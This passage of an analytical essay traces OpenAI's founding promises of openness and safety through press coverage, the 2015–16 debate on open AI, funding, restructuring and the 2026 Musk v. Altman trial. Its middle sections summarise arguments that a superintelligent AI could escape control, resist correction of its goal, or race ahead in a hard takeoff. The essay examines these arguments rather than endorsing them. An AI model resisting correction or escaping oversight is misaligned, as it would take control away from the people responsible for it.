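Five of the seven reports mention Musk's fears, but they differ on what he feared. Quartz cited his signature on the July letter about autonomous weapons and his $10m for AI safety research. AFP gave "Terminator"-type killer robots as an example of the risks. SiliconANGLE went furthest. It said the phrase "benefit humanity as a whole" referred to killer robots, and supported this by describing a South Korean gun turret that can identify and track targets. The founders' announcement does not mention weapons. CNN seems to have merged separate events. It reported that Musk had joined Hawking, Bill Gates and others that year in warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but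 Musk had made that comparison the previous year.

CNN's report is still the best of the seven on the safety rationale. It quotes Musk's view that people are unlikely to remain in charge of the planet if something is smarter than they are, which at least identifies loss of control as the danger. It also quotes Altman's preference for "distributed artificial intelligence" over AI "controlled by a single company", which does not obviously address Musk's concern. Altman gave a more personal reason for starting the laboratory, saying he slept better knowing he could have some influence.

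CNN was also the only one of the seven to report that OpenAI might keep some research private if it had safety concerns. Higginbotham wrote in Fortune that OpenAI would make "any advances" public, although she then quoted the announcement's weaker promise. A reader who relied on her summary would have expected much more openness than the founders had offered, and would have had more reason to feel misled when OpenAI later withheld something.

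### Criticism at the launch

Higginbotham welcomed OpenAI but questioned why its backers and staff all came from technology. She wanted it to include people from Washington and activists who believed that algorithms had already treated their communities unfairly. She argued that programmers train machines with their own biases and goals, so the results may reflect the world those programmers want. In an update, she noted that the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, which was inviting lawyers, philosophers and activists to join its discussions, had started in London the same day.

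Her criticism applies to a part of the founders' argument that Lawrence did not address. They wanted an institution that would put "a good outcome for all" above its own interest, but somebody has to decide what a good outcome is. Under Altman's unpublished plan from June, five people would make that decision, all wealthy technology entrepreneurs or investors. Higginbotham could not have known this, but it makes her complaint look stronger.

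Her colleague Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, agreed with her about the missing policymakers and consumer advocates, but did not fear intelligent machines. He had studied history at college, and thought it suggested that people eventually harness their technology. That is some comfort about ordinary inventions but weak evidence about superintelligence, because no earlier technology could plan or act against the people trying to harness it.

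MIT Technology Review doubted that the danger was near. Its reporter had spent the week at NIPS, where one symposium dealt with ethical issues from unemployment to the survival of the human race. Most sessions, however, covered new mathematical methods and were hardly alarming. The reporter expected AI to need much more than deep learning to reach "even toddler-like levels of intelligence". Deep-learning systems later far outperformed toddlers at language and mathematics, so the technical sessions in 2015 were a poor guide to how fast the field would move.

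### Who journalists relied on

None of the seven reports quotes an independent researcher on whether OpenAI's plan would make AI safer. Quartz and CNN interviewed Altman, while the others relied mainly on the announcement, and some added the journalist's own opinion. Four of the seven headlines name Musk. Lawrence's article was unusual because it came from an expert with no role at OpenAI, who examined part of the plan and found a gap in it within three days of the launch.

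Research suggests that this reliance on companies and their executives was common in British AI coverage, at least a few years later. In December 2018, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford published *An Industry-Led Debate*, a factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen. It analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets, combining counts with a closer reading of the articles.

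The Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) found that nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. Musk alone appeared in 12% of the articles. It also found that journalists rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problems that companies proposed to solve with it.

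These figures describe coverage in general and date from well after the launch, so they cannot show how the British press treated OpenAI in 2015. The sample included articles about running shoes and sex robots. A mention of Musk might have concerned Tesla's cars rather than his warnings, and a non-profit run by technology executives is hard to classify as "industry". Still, OpenAI's launch was an announcement by famous executives, and the researchers found that such events dominated news about AI.

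Brennen linked the pattern to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. Those cuts may explain some of the quick reports that repeated the founders' text, but not the whole pattern. Higginbotham had covered AI for some time, and MIT Technology Review's reporter had just spent a week among the researchers, yet neither quoted anyone outside OpenAI about its plan.

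## The dispute over openness and the fate of the promises, December 2015 to 2026

Lawrence had questioned whether publishing code would spread the power of AI. On 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander questioned whether spreading that power was desirable. In *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex, he argued that OpenAI might help the world's most careless developer build a machine that nobody could control.

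Alexander was responding partly to Steven Levy's interview with Altman and Musk, in which Altman went further than the announcement and said that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". Alexander also quoted the announcement's sentence about distributing AI, but he used the version without the word "safely", the only condition relevant to his objection. The word alone would hardly have satisfied him, since the founders had not explained who would judge what was safe.

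### Dr Good and Dr Amoral

Levy had asked what would happen if "Dr. Evil" used OpenAI's work. Alexander thought this was the wrong danger to worry about. He wrote that people had no right to expect that anybody at all could control the first superintelligence.

He imagined a race between two other developers. Dr Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test it for as long as necessary. Dr Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr Amoral wins if they start even. Dr Good can win only with a head start, which might come from recruiting the best researchers. But if Dr Good publishes every discovery, Dr Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on while Dr Good is still testing.

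This argument assumes that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Alexander pointed out that programs rarely work as intended the first time. Even after years of refinement, Google Maps occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff. Google could correct its maps, but a machine more capable than its makers might resist correction if it was built to pursue a fixed goal, because changing the goal would stop it from achieving the original one.

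He also worried about a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence that leaves others little time to catch up. In his own example, which starts below human level, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. His main evidence was evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He inferred that once researchers have a few basic principles, the rest may be mostly a matter of size, and the birth canal does not limit a computer's size as it does a human brain's. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people went from spears to nuclear weapons largely by accumulating knowledge over many generations rather than by growing better brains.

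Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he thought the plan was unnecessary in that case, because governments could restrain a monopolist as they had threatened to restrain Microsoft. If a company's AI could overpower a government before officials noticed, that would be a hard takeoff, and sharing the research would be reckless. He was probably too confident about governments. A company could gain lasting influence over its regulators without being able to defeat an army, and the founders could reasonably worry about that even if progress was slow.

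### How much a month's lead is worth

The founders replied to Levy that many comparable AIs would keep one bad actor in check. Altman thought the worse danger was a single, far more powerful AI with "nothing to counteract it". Whether the AIs stay comparable depends on how fast they improve.

Suppose a single number measures an AI's capability and doubles at regular intervals, and the leader's closest rival is always one month behind. The ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's is then 2 raised to the power of one month divided by the doubling time.

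| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with a rival one month behind |
|---|---|
| One year | About 6% higher |
| Three months | About 26% higher |
| One month | Twice as high |
| Three days | About 1,000 times as high |

A handful of rivals could plausibly restrain the leader if capability doubles yearly, but not if it doubles every three days. Openness would help by shortening the time rivals need to copy and run the leader's system, but at the faster rate, even a rival who needed only three days would have half the leader's capability.

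AI progress up to December 2026 has been fast, but several companies have models of roughly similar ability, so the balance Altman described has at least been possible. This is some evidence against Alexander's version of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from the intelligence of a cow to superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI can do most AI research itself.

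Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who had started a petition for transparency in AI, answered Alexander in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He stressed the scale of computing resources that the first human-level AI would require. Dr Amoral would therefore need a supercomputer as well as the plans. If code without computers is nearly useless, as Lawrence had argued, then publishing it gives ordinary people less power than the founders hoped and a reckless individual less than Alexander feared. People at large rival companies and in governments would be best placed to exploit it, and some of them might still be careless.

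Nick Bostrom, whose book had shaped Alexander's argument, published a longer analysis in 2016, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He distinguished several kinds of openness. According to the abstract, quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the competition around the time that advanced AI arrives. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend a few months on safety, but one with a lead of only a few days may lose the race if it uses any safety method that causes a delay. Bostrom did not claim to have settled the question, which divided people who worked on AI safety. In *Clopen AI*, a survey of the debate for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power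 to create AGI and determine its values.

### "Yup"

The founders had read Alexander's post by 2 January 2016. That day Musk forwarded them an email from someone whose name is redacted in the court record. The sender had seen Musk and Altman praising open source in interviews, and warned that it was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. The sender linked to Alexander's post and asked for counter-arguments.

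Sutskever replied within an hour and offered none. He summarised Alexander's argument accurately, adding that the unscrupulous developer would need an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He then wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as their research approached that point. He took the organisation's name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it was built, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

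Within a month of the launch, the founders privately regarded openness about research as temporary, and Sutskever's stated reason for being open in the meantime was hiring. Karpathy had already said in public that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything, so this was not exactly a secret reversal, but it was very different from what Altman had told Levy. In the main text of its March 2024 statement, OpenAI quoted the exchange to show that Musk had understood that openness was temporary, and ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment.

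Sutskever's plan partly meets Alexander's objection, because a laboratory that stops publishing in time does not give Dr Amoral the final steps. But the laboratory has to recognise when to stop, and the founders had written in December that nobody could predict when human-level AI would be within reach. Alexander had hoped that OpenAI had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman's proposed bylaw, which required the board's consent to release dangerous technology, would have been such a process, but readers of the announcement did not know about it.

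Brockman gave a more public version of the policy in March 2016, when a fact checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He answered that this seemed best in the short term, but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". OpenAI would still give away "all the benefits of all of our research", he said. Musk approved the answers. It is much harder to check whether a company shares the benefits of its research than whether it publishes the research, and a company could claim to share the benefits by offering a free product.

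### The money and the computers

OpenAI's 2024 statement also gives the best available figures for how much of the promised $1bn was raised. By then the non-profit had raised less than $45m from Musk and more than $90m from other donors. If the other donors gave close to $90m, the total was about $135m, less than a seventh of the amount in the headlines. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38m.

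The founders had warned in 2015 that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years, so the slow start did not break their promise. But most of the $1bn never arrived, even after eight years. According to OpenAI, Musk withheld funding in late 2017 during an argument about who would control the organisation, and Reid Hoffman covered the salaries. Musk had privately promised to make up whatever the other donors did not provide, but did not do so. The non-profit still raised more than the $100m that Altman and Brockman had originally planned for.

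OpenAI explains what came next by saying that even $1bn would have been too little. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that they could not yet build AI because "we lack key ideas", and that large clusters of computers helped but were less important. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, writing that engineers had learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. Until then, universities could keep up with Google because its extra machines let it run more experiments but not bigger ones.

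A month later Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, to 5,000. He estimated that they would cost $12m to buy and up to $6m to run for a year, and that Google's Brain team had around 100,000. He still thought that several important ideas were missing, but expected researchers to find them with enough hardware. OpenAI published these emails in December 2024 to justify its search for investors, so it had a motive to choose ones about cost. The emails still show a real change of mind, and every leading AI company has since spent enormous sums on computers.

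Lawrence was therefore right that good algorithms were not enough, and the shortage of computing power proved even more serious than he had suggested. He was less right about data. OpenAI's main project in 2017 was a program for the video game Dota 2, which generated its own data by playing against itself. Sutskever called this getting "something out of nothing". OpenAI later trained its language models largely on text from the internet, which Google and Facebook did not own. It did not need the personal data that Lawrence thought gave those companies their advantage, though it did need a great deal of money.

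### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

By the summer of 2017 the founders were discussing a company that could take investors' money. Brockman's notes of a conversation in July record Musk's view that a non-profit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". In September Musk had a company registered as a possible new home for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the talks failed because he wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The others objected to giving one person so much power over the technology, and the same fear had led them to start the laboratory. Musk left in February 2018.

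In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company inside the non-profit, whose board controlled it. Investors' returns were capped, at a generous 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. The founders could no longer argue, as they had in 2015, that their researchers had no financial obligations to anyone.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The directors of this kind of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. The company Musk created in September 2017 had the same legal form. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, compared with Microsoft's 27%, and kept the right to appoint the directors.

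Whether this breaks the 2015 promise depends on which part of it one cares about. A non-profit still exists and formally has final authority. OpenAI valued the non-profit's stake at around $130bn, so the non-profit is far richer than any of the donors could have expected. But the founders' safety rationale was that people without a profit motive would make better decisions about dangerous technology, and OpenAI's decisions now affect the wealth of its investors and most of its staff. The power to appoint directors protects safety only if the non-profit is willing to use it when safety and profit conflict.

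### Openness from GPT-2 onwards

OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. The first prominent example came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue text fairly convincingly. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the full one because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the largest in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay looks excessive now, given how weak the model was, but it let outsiders study smaller versions first and closely matched Brockman's answer to Wired.

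After that, caution and commercial interest both gave OpenAI reasons to withhold its work, which makes its motives harder to judge. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the trained model. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years. In 2016 he had expected the laboratory to share less as its work became dangerous, but the work's growing commercial value was at least part of the reason it did.

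In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models since GPT-2 that anyone could download. Before the release, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might achieve. This test in effect applied the condition that OpenAI had deleted from its announcement ten years earlier.

As of December 2026, OpenAI publishes some of its research and reports on the safety tests of its new models, but people can use its strongest models only through its own products and those of its partners. This roughly matches the mix that Bostrom favoured, with more openness about safety than about science and code, but not Altman's promise to Levy. OpenAI argued in 2024 that it keeps to its mission by offering free access to hundreds of millions of people. Free access spreads the benefits, as Sutskever and Brockman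 had intended, but little of the power, because OpenAI can change or withdraw the model at any time.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in February 2024 and moved the case to a federal court that August. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the claim that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust, though she called the evidence unclear, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April.

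Each side told the jury a different story about the founding. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, "stole a charity" whose mission was the "safe, open development of artificial intelligence" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk testified that Altman had assured him, in writing and in conversation, that OpenAI was "committed to being open-sourced and a charity" (Courthouse News Service).

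OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that the parties were in court because Musk "didn't get his way with OpenAI". According to The Decoder (2026), the company's lawyers argued that his donations came without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. OpenAI also said that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor of xAI, which he started in 2023.

The released emails weaken Musk's claim about open source, since he had agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science. His attempt to create a for-profit company in 2017 also makes it harder to believe that he gave money only on condition that OpenAI would never have one. But neither point settles what OpenAI owed the public, because a charity's assets are meant to serve its stated purpose, whatever one of its donors may have wanted.

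On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had argued that the harm he alleged took place before the cut-off dates for his claims, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021 for the first, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The jury was only advisory, so the decision was the judge's. She adopted the finding at once and dismissed the claims, saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it. Fortune (2026) noted that the jurors had not ruled on whether OpenAI violated its non-profit structure, so the verdict is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept its promises.

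The court did not examine the safety rationale either. Molo asked what Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had signed both 2015 letters, could discuss as a witness, and the judge answered that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The Guardian's headline on 30 April was about the judge cutting off Musk's "doomsday talk".

Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", as the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported. His chances look poor because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact, according to the German broadcaster DW. The law professor Shubha Ghosh, in Syracuse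 University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought that such rulings could be appealed only in very rare circumstances.

In mid-June The Next Web (2026) was still reporting that Musk's lawyers intended to appeal, and it is unclear how far the appeal had progressed by December 2026. Part of the California case may also continue before Gonzalez Rogers. In July, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that she had issued an order that could lead to a hearing of Musk's competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, although she seemed sceptical of them. Musk's companies have a separate competition case against OpenAI in Texas, which concerns the market for chatbots rather than the promises of 2015. It will go before a jury in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese report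 based on Reuters.
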